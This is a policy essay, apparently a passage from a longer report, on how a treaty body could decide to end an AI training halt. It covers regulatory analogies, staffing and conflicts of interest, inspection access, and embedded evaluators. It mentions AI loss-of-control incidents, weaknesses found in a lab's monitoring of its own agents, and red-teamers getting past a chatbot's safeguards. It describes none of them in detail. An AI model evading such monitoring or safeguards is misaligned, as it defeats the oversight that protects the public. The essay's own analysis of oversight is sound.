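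Faster reviews may have reduced drug safety. Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then were more likely to need severe safety warnings or to leave the market. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data, they found no statistically significant effect. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and so had an interest in defending the agency, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong.

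Later evidence gives some support to the worry about rushing. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in those periods later had more serious side effects, especially those that regulators had rushed most. No law imposes these deadlines, so the officials seem to have been trying to meet their own targets.

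*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew at no more than about 56,000. But one painkiller, Vioxx, could reverse that result. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease, about 44% of them fatal. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, the total for Vioxx alone is more than 600,000 years. This estimate also comes from a model, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. Still, a regulator that decides quickly and is nearly always right can do more harm than good if one of its rare mistakes is large enough.

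### How Japan restarted its reactors

Regulators sometimes allow a halted activity to resume. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's 54 nuclear reactors gradually went offline. In 2012 the government restarted two of them on its own authority, but later that year parliament set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), whose five commissioners decide whether a reactor meets the safety standards. The NRA published new standards in July 2013 and has since reviewed the reactors one at a time.

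The first reactor to restart under the new standards was at Sendai, in southern Japan. It restarted in August 2015, about two years after its owner applied. Others took far longer. A reactor at Onagawa restarted in October 2024, almost eleven years after its owner applied, and one at Tomari waited twelve years for approval alone. By early 2026, utilities had restarted 15 reactors.

Fear of blame is only one possible reason for the long waits. Utilities had to investigate earthquake faults and build sea walls, and judges ordered some approved reactors to stop. By custom, a utility also waits for the governor's consent before restarting a reactor. The NRA approved the design of a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2017, then barred the owner from operating the plant for more than two years over security failures. The governor agreed to the restart in November 2025, and the reactor started up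 in January 2026.

In November 2024 the NRA refused an application for the first time. Japan Atomic Power could not rule out an active fault beneath a reactor it owned at Tsuruga, and the standards forbid important buildings on such a fault. The company had also rewritten some of its geological data, which held up the review. The burden of proof was on the company, so the NRA did not have to prove that the fault was active. Under an AI halt, a laboratory that had to rule out every hidden capability would face a similar burden, and might find it much harder to meet.

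When the NRA was about to approve the Sendai plant in 2014, its chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said it had checked whether the plant met the standards and was not saying that the plant was safe. This was honest, and it probably made approval easier, because the commissioners could answer a narrow question without promising that nothing would go wrong. But the government had said it would rely on the NRA's judgment about safety, so each could blame the other if there was another accident. An AI panel that merely certified test results could leave the same gap in responsibility, unless the treaty specified who had to judge the overall risk.

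The wait also caused harm that was hard to see. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices after the shutdown led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's largest cities by 2014. Families could not know whether a relative was among them. Many of these deaths came before the NRA could have approved anything, so they resulted mainly from the original halt.

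### Dangerous viruses and the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2014 the White House suspended government funding for some "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous or easier to spread. Accidents at government laboratories that summer had raised doubts about safety. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let ten of them resume as exceptions.

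The government then asked an advisory board of scientists what to do. A consulting firm prepared a study of more than 1,000 pages for the board, but had too little data on laboratory accidents to calculate the absolute risk with confidence. The board reported in May 2016 that most of this research needed no new restrictions, but that a small group of the most worrying experiments needed extra review. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and the health department began reviewing such projects individually.

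So officials ended this halt without settling how dangerous the research was. They replaced a general ban with case-by-case permission, which an AI council could also do. But after years of accusations that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025. Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from, which suggests that officials who lift a halt can be blamed even if nobody proves that they caused harm.

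The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was a simpler case. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused flight-control software to push the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, grounded the plane in March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later. By then Boeing had rewritten the software to compare two sensors and to stop it overpowering the pilots. FAA staff had checked the changes in simulators and test flights, and the agency's head, a former airline pilot, had flown the plane.

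Other regulators examined the same repair separately. Canada and the European Union let the MAX fly again in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The FAA could act sooner because investigators had found a specific fault, and engineers could test the repair on the same aircraft that passengers would board. Canada's laboratory could similarly test a repaired computer network, but it could not test a larger model before training it.

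### When caution is right

A supporter of the halt could accept that drug regulators are often too cautious and still want an AI panel to be much more cautious than they are. An essay published by FEE, an American free-market organisation, argues that mistaken drug approvals get corrected because the harm comes to light, while mistaken refusals almost never do. For AI, the reverse is closer to the truth, because a laboratory can apply again after a refusal, but nobody can recall a model once it has been copied.

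If wrongly resuming would cost 10,000 instead of 100, training should resume only when the chance of harm is below 20 ÷ 10,020, or 0.2%. Waiting is also more attractive if it brings new evidence. Suppose, in the original example, that one more year would cost 4 if training was in fact safe, and would show for certain whether it was. Waiting is then better whenever

(1 − p) × 4 < p × 100

or whenever the chance of harm is above 3.8%. This is much closer to the 2% that the blame-averse panel demanded than to the original 16.7%. But the argument works only if the extra year really does teach the panel something, which critics of the MIRI agreement doubt.

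Blame would also make a panel more cautious when the possible harm is irreversible. If the panel felt only a tenth of the harm from waiting, it would lower the 0.2% limit to about 0.02%. Some people would welcome that extra caution when human survival is at stake. Others would reply that delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies of a disease that a later model might have helped to cure.

The opposite worry is that commercial pressure would outweigh the fear of blame. After the first MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that, without a repair, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months later. Grounding the fleet would have immediately cost Boeing and the airlines money, while the passengers at risk did not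 know they were the ones in danger.

The most visible costs of an AI halt would likewise fall on a few rich companies and their governments. If this led a panel to treat wrongly waiting as three times as bad as it really is, the panel would let training resume whenever the chance of harm was below 60 ÷ 160, or 37.5%. Whether training is more likely to resume too late or too early depends largely on who has the final say. Experts with secure jobs would probably be too cautious, because they would get little credit for a successful resumption. A government whose companies were losing money would have more reason to be too hasty.

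### Making the panel answer for delay

Treaty drafters could set a deadline for the panel to answer each request. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes how Congress can set target dates or firm deadlines for American agencies, and add penalties for missing them. The drafters would also have to decide what happens if the panel doesn't answer in time. Automatic permission would be too risky for a large training run, and automatic refusal would let nervous members block a request by waiting. Instead, the request could go to the council of states, along with the panel's unfinished analysis.

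The drug studies suggest that the panel would also need a safeguard against rushed decisions. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief on the research by Cohen and colleagues, proposes spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or holding some of the rushed ones for a second review before they take effect. An AI panel could hold any permission it granted in the last days before a deadline for a similar review. This would delay the laboratory by a few weeks, but the review would happen before it trained the model.

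A panel that refuses should have to say which part of the safety case failed and what evidence would change its mind. Japan Atomic Power knew that its problem was the geological fault under the reactor. If Canada's laboratory were given reasons this specific, it could decide whether to do more work or give up, and the states would notice if the panel raised an unrelated objection the next time. A frightened member could still find another doubt, because there is always some uncertainty about a new technology.

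Publishing the costs of delay could make the panel take them more seriously. In the original example, a panel that felt half the cost of wrongly waiting, instead of a tenth, would accept up to a 9.1% chance of harm. But the estimates would be speculative, and AI companies would be eager to supply large ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that patients, doctors, companies and others advise the FDA on the costs of each kind of error, while FDA officials alone decide on the drug. States could similarly agree on how to value both errors, and have economists with no stake in the result publish estimates of both costs together.

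Scheduled reviews would stop the panel from prolonging the halt by leaving requests unanswered. But members could still attend a review and change nothing, as governments did under the whaling moratorium, where the treaty only required them to consider new limits. A better rule would require the panel to state every six months the highest compute limit it could support, and to publish how each member voted. Members would then be on record for keeping the limit unchanged, just as they would be for raising it.

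## Who would staff the body?

A panel that has to explain its decisions needs members who can tell a sound safety case from a weak one. Many of the people best able to judge safety cases work for companies that would profit from resuming training, and the public institutes that employ some of the others are small.

### Where the expertise is

The share of new AI doctorate holders from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Stanford University's AI Index gives a similar figure for 2022. Nobody keeps an agreed list of leading researchers, but the index also reports that companies built nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024.

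Pay explains much of the difficulty in hiring technical staff. At the top AI companies, they can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and a few have received hundreds of millions, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The EU office was offering $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, pays most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its September 2026 job advert, *Misuse Red Team*. The top of that range is about $195,000, so an engineer leaving a $1 million job would take a pay cut of about 80%. Even so, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty".

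The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. The New York Times put the total at roughly 100 in May 2026, but that figure probably covers only technical staff, since AISI reports more than 100 of them on its website. AISI has a budget of £66 million a year, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government plans to add £120 million.

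The EU AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. About 40 more posts should open in 2027 across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

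The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was recently given a new name that includes "super intelligence", is smaller still. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI employs fewer than about 80 people. CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to make the centre permanent, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

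A body deciding on Canada's request would need at least four kinds of expertise, some harder to find outside the companies than others.

| Expertise | Use in Canada's case | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Predicting how a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would differ from smaller ones | Almost entirely at the leading developers |
| Evaluation | Measuring what a model can do and finding ways around its safeguards | Developers, public institutes and independent groups such as METR |
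| Security | Checking whether a thief could steal the model or the model could get out | Intelligence agencies and security firms, though few have had to contain an AI agent |
| Risk analysis | Judging whether the evidence supports the whole safety case | Nuclear power, aviation and insurance, though few of these analysts know AI |

People outside AI companies can learn to evaluate models more easily than they can learn to train them. The leader of AISI's red team is 25 and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. His team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained, according to The New York Times. The institute claims on its website to have "privileged access" to developers' approaches, so it may know the general methods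 without the details. An outsider can learn to get past a model's safeguards in a few months, but it is much harder to learn which surprises in a training run are normal and which are reasons to stop it without having worked on a very large one.

### Insiders and people who left

If the panel excluded everyone who had worked for an AI company in the past five years, its members would know current methods mainly from what the laboratory chose to tell them. Britain and the US evidently saw this problem. Both made hiring people with experience at frontier companies a performance target for their AI institutes, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*.

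People from the companies often own shares, though, and these can be worth millions. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, a decision he called "expensive" but right. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 it looked as though it could soon be worth $900 billion. A $100,000 stake would have grown to more than $20 million over that period, before allowing for any new shares the company issued. A panel member who kept such a stake could gain more from one vote than from a career in public service.

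Selling shares doesn't remove the incentive created by possible future jobs. Suppose an examiner earns $195,000 a year and a developer would pay $1 million a year. If approving that developer's run raised the examiner's chance of getting the job from 10% to 30%, the approval would be worth an expected $161,000 a year to the examiner. The examiner could work this out without any offer from the developer.

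A past employer can also be a political problem. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the post of CAISI director after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The Commerce Department said only that it was moving in a different direction and that Burns was still being onboarded (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026)). His successor left after three months, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). If one government can object to a researcher because of a company it dislikes, negotiators should expect Washington and Beijing to object to each other's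 nominees for much weaker reasons.

Researchers who quit over safety know the methods and may no longer have a financial stake, but companies could challenge their impartiality. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. His resignation post, which warned that AI could end humanity, had more than 115 million views. A company whose application he rejected would cite that post as evidence of bias.

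It would be a mistake to exclude such people while admitting those who stayed. Someone who has spent ten years building frontier models has also formed a view about whether building them is acceptable, but has had less reason to announce it. A treaty should treat financial interests and opinions differently, because people can sell their shares but can't get rid of their opinions that way. It could bar financial interests outright and appoint people with differing opinions.

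### What existing bodies allow

The EU's AI Act prioritises independence for its scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members on renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it.

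This keeps an OpenAI engineer from judging an OpenAI model, but it also excludes almost everyone who is training frontier models today. That loss is tolerable for a panel that raises alarms, because the Commission can investigate before it acts. A panel that had to approve a training run would need their expertise more. The renewable term is also a weakness, since a member who wants another two years has a reason not to annoy the Commission.

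The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on representation. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their backgrounds include the private sector, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

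The nationality limit stops any country from filling the panel with its own people. It also limits the US and China to four of the 40 seats between them, although their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Most other countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to the panel's first report (summarised in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). A halt body with the same limit would turn away many of the people it needed most.

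Disclosure did not prevent a dispute over one member. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine objected that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not reject a single name. A treaty could let a state challenge individual nominees before an independent ethics officer, though rival states would probably use the procedure against each other's best candidates.

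The panel has worked fairly quickly since then. It published a preliminary report on 1 July and a brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, about two months after the attack. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control. It reviews existing research and, for its first report, included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This approach makes its findings hard to dismiss but would be little help in judging a new control method that only one laboratory has tried.

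The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and has verified the destruction of weapons stockpiles, normally limits its professional staff, including inspectors, to seven years of service. States wanted to prevent any official or nationality from holding a post indefinitely, but the organisation also loses experienced people as a result. If everyone served the full seven years, a body with 210 staff would have to recruit and train 30 replacements every year. Member states have had to allow exceptions so that the organisation could keep or rehire experienced inspectors. Under the same limit, nobody on staff at the start of a ten-year AI halt would still be there at the end.

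The ozone treaty's technology panel goes furthest in admitting industry. Governments nominate its members, who serve renewable terms of up to four years. Employees of companies that make or use the chemicals may join, but they must declare their interests and step aside from matters in which they have a direct stake. This keeps practical knowledge on the panel, but it works only if enough members without a stake remain to settle each question. An AI panel that admitted developers' staff would often have too few such members, because nearly all developers would gain from an early resumption.

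### Hiring for a halt

The same rules need not apply to everyone. If nine people vote on Canada's request and 200 others test models and examine data centres, the states can insist that the nine have no financial ties. It should be possible to find nine such people, but it would be harder to find 200. A biased junior tester also does less harm than a biased voter if others can repeat the tester's work.

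Higher pay is the simplest remedy for the shortage, and states can afford it. Paying fifty experienced training engineers $1 million a year each would cost $50 million, a little over half of AISI's current annual budget. Britain already pays a technical allowance that nearly doubles the basic salary at the top of the institute's scale. Legislators might object to officials earning several times a president's salary, and no government would match the largest industry packages. But the body only needs to attract people who already have some interest in the work, and paying them close to ordinary industry salaries would also make a later job in industry less tempting.

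Secondment, in which a company lends an employee who later returns, would supply current knowledge fastest. A seconded engineer could sell all their shares in the company first, but would still have a conflict of interest because they would expect to return to their job. A Google engineer who inspected an OpenAI model would also learn a competitor's secrets. Seconded staff could therefore teach the body's own examiners how large training runs work, but should not examine a particular laboratory or vote. Evaluators embedded in a company might gain some of the same knowledge without ever being its employees.

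Divestment rules would have to cover any unvested stock employees have as well as the shares they already own, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. American law lets officials who must sell assets defer the capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved funds, and treaty members could offer something similar. But a broad stock market fund would contain large holdings in companies that sell chips and computing power to AI developers, so voting members might need to hold mostly government bonds.

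A cooling-off period before appointment would weaken appointees' old loyalties, but their knowledge would become outdated. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, methods improve about ninefold in two years. Progress would be slower during a halt that also restricted research, so a two-year wait would leave appointees much less out of date than it would now. A cooling-off period would be hard to apply to the first appointees, because the body would need staff immediately.

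A cooling-off period would deal more directly with examiners' hopes of a future job at a developer. The treaty could bar examiners from working for a developer for two years after they leave, and pay their salaries in the meantime. For an examiner who serves seven years, the two extra years would add about 29% to what the body spends on their salary. Without this pay, the rule would mostly discourage people from applying.

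The paid ban would fit well with a single fixed term. A member who can't be reappointed has no reason to please the governments that appointed them, but has more reason to please a future employer, which is why the ban is needed. The terms should also be long. The European Commission (2026) is recruiting for the AI Office on one-year contracts that it can extend to a total of six years. An official on such a contract could depend on a superior's goodwill for each extension, which a fixed six-year contract would avoid. Staggered terms would keep everyone from leaving in the same year.

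The halt might free up researchers to staff the body. Developers would still need people to run existing models and build products, but specialists in the largest training runs would have much less to do. Hiring them could also keep some from joining a secret project. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, funded partly by the US, the European Union and Japan, had a similar aim. From 1994 it paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so that they would not sell their skills to other governments.

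The supply of qualified people would shrink over time, because they would lose skills they weren't allowed to use. After a long gap between nuclear submarine designs, Britain's shipbuilder had lost so much expertise that it needed American engineers to help with the next class. New examiners could practise on models below the compute limit, but they would learn little about the problems that appear only in larger runs. If the treaty allowed exceptions like those in the MIRI agreement, the body could place its trainees in each supervised run, though this would give the trainees a reason to want more such runs.

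## What would the body need to see, and would it be let in?

Even well-qualified examiners can judge only what a developer or government lets them see. To decide whether Canada's laboratory may train at 10²⁵ FLOP, they would need to examine its training plan, the smaller models on which it tried its control method, and the record of what went wrong. Most of this material is secret, and its owners have reasons not to share it.

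| What the body would need | Who holds it | Why they would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained parameters), or supervised use of them | The developer | Anyone with a copy can run the model and strip out its safeguards |
| Training code and data | The developer | Rivals could copy the methods, and the data may include personal records |
| Results of internal tests | The developer | Bad results could delay approval, and good ones tell rivals what is possible |
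| Incident records | The developer and anyone its systems harmed | Lawyers and regulators could use them |
| Security arrangements | The developer and its data centres | A description of the defences helps an attacker |
| Findings on weapons-related abilities | Governments and some developers | They could help someone build a weapon, or reveal what a government knows |

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer facing such a lawsuit would hesitate to hand over more incident records.

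Canada's laboratory might not hold all the evidence about its own model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's CAISI tests OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. If a government classified such results, the developer would need permission to share them.

The kind of access the body has to a model matters as much as having access at all. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. A tester who can only chat with the finished product can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from a filter added later. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also received a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning.

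Even with full access, the experts would still have to guess how a model would behave in situations they hadn't tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

### How chemical and nuclear inspectors protect secrets

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected state can then use a procedure called managed access, which allows it to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. It may also have inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. But a state that gives less than full access must make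 every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way.

A separate annex on confidentiality requires the inspectorate to request only the information it needs and to classify what it receives. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. A commission hears disputes about leaks, and the director-general can discipline staff. The organisation itself is not liable if a staff member reveals a secret. That would be a serious gap for AI, where a training method could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor.

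Nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real confrontation, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it also required that samples taken in the United States never leave the country for analysis.

The IAEA has similar rules. It must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and a state can ask it to examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises rather than in Vienna. A state can also reject individual inspectors. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, saying it wanted to protect their design. After months of argument, the agency accepted an arrangement that let its inspectors account for the uranium without seeing the centrifuges in full. Canada's laboratory might likewise let examiners measure what its control method achieves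 while hiding parts of how it works. This would be harder than accounting for uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because the method's flaws may lie in the hidden part.

These bodies have leaked, and outsiders have tried to break in. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran routinely reach journalists within hours of going to member states. In 2012 hackers published nuclear experts' contact details, which they had taken from one of the agency's old servers. In April 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers they had caught trying to break into the chemical weapons inspectorate's wireless network in The Hague. AI evaluators are targets too. METR reports in its *Updates* (2026) that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

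No company is known to have lost a trade secret through these incidents, which is some reassurance. But a body that stored copies of frontier models would be a much more tempting target than one that stored records of uranium. It would be safer for the body to examine models where they are and keep no copies.

### The MIRI agreement's rules, step by step

Scher and colleagues take much of this approach in their draft. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the state must send the technical body a report that includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The body's staff can review this material at the training site or through a secure connection. The state supervises them, and a log records what they open. If the developer shows them too little, they can refuse the run.

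American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the code uses only approved methods. Inspectors from either country can demand changes or decline to sign, but they may not take away data or storage devices. The body also agrees in advance which small changes the developer may make during the run. The body can ask for the finished model and, during training, for checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model.

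The ban on removing data makes sense because weights are easy to carry. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. But inspectors can still remember what they read, and a valuable training idea may take only a few sentences to explain. The whitelist limits this risk because the body already knows every method on it, though Canada's laboratory would have to reveal its new control method to get it listed.

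Two other provisions weaken the protection. The developer must give checkpoints to the technical body on request, and the body must pass everything it receives or generates to the US and China unfiltered. Read literally, these provisions would send a Canadian model given to the body to both countries. Scher and colleagues also tell the body to guard commercial and state secrets, and they were probably thinking of reports when they wrote the sharing rule. Negotiators would need to explicitly exclude the models themselves from that rule.

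It is unclear whether the US and China would accept these rules for their own laboratories. The draft treats them equally, which helps, but whichever country is ahead has more to lose when the other's inspectors read its code. That loss would matter less during a halt, because neither country could legally do a large training run using what it learned, but it would matter more as the end of the halt approached, when the examiners would need to see the most.

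Military sites would be even harder to inspect. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. This would reassure the host, but it could make the other side suspicious, and Scher and colleagues admit that different treatment might seem unfair. A government with evidence of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection within 24 hours, but the US and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory.

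The rules are probably good enough for checking that permitted runs stay small and use known methods. They are less suited to a resumption decision, which also depends on how earlier models behaved. The body can request further documents about a run, but a developer could argue that incidents involving an older model are irrelevant to the new one. A treaty should list incident records and internal test results alongside the code and data.

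### Britain loses access for a few weeks

Britain's AISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, and events in September 2026 showed how easily it could lose that access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, although American testers had received it. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to sources quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

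Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported on 25 September that the administration wanted to be sure American models were secure before partners received them. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month. Either American officials had already cleared Astra, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

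The US lifted the block on Sunday 11 October, CNA reports. Bloomberg's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the change on Monday after lobbying for it. He said the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Asked whether this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

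Britain is a close American ally, and its institute is the best-funded of its kind. If a request from one White House office could interrupt the institute's work, an international body with Chinese members could not rely on goodwill for access. A treaty would at least make refusing access a breach. It could also deny permission to any developer that withheld evidence, as the MIRI agreement does. This would work well when a developer wants approval for a larger run, but it would give the body much less leverage when it needs evidence for lowering the limit, because developers would then have nothing to gain by cooperating.

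### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will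 generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the six evaluators' work.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly and already runs a joint business group with it.

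OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. The evaluators can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. That criticism seems fair, since an employee can come across a problem that nobody thought to test for.

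Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an international body would need a rule that protects employees who answer its questions. The MIRI agreement has one, which also cancels any confidentiality contract that would stop someone from reporting a violation.

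The closest thing so far to a trial of supervised on-site review took place at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them and lent them devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in how the company monitored its own AI agents, so a three-week review can produce useful results even under these restrictions.

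But the visit ended before they could check OpenAI's repairs. They had still not done so when they published their summary on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. A body deciding on resumption would need the right to return and repeat its tests before it gave permission.

### Asking to be trusted

OpenAI received a 61-page report from that review, while the public got a broad summary. Reuters reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. An international body would often face similar limits. It might have excellent reasons to approve Canada's request but be unable to show them to the other governments affected by the decision.

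Suppose Beijing gives the Canadian system an even chance of being safe. It believes that an honest panel would approve 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, so approval from a panel it fully trusted would raise its confidence to 90%. Now suppose it also sees a 40% chance that the panel is biased and would approve anything. Its confidence after an approval is then

(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) ÷ [(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4)] = 0.94 ÷ 1.40

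or about 67%. The panel's work is equally good in both cases, but Beijing can't check it.

Published summaries help if reviewers are free to disagree with the developer and to say what is missing. METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and said publicly that the report did not "adequately" support its conclusion. Readers could learn that without seeing Anthropic's secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI similarly lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its findings, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

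The body should also publish its members' disagreements. In 2019 someone leaked an internal assessment that cast doubt on the chemical weapons inspectorate's report about an attack in Douma, Syria. Russia used the assessment to challenge the report, and an inquiry later found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. If the inspectorate had published the dissent with its report, the leak would have done less damage.

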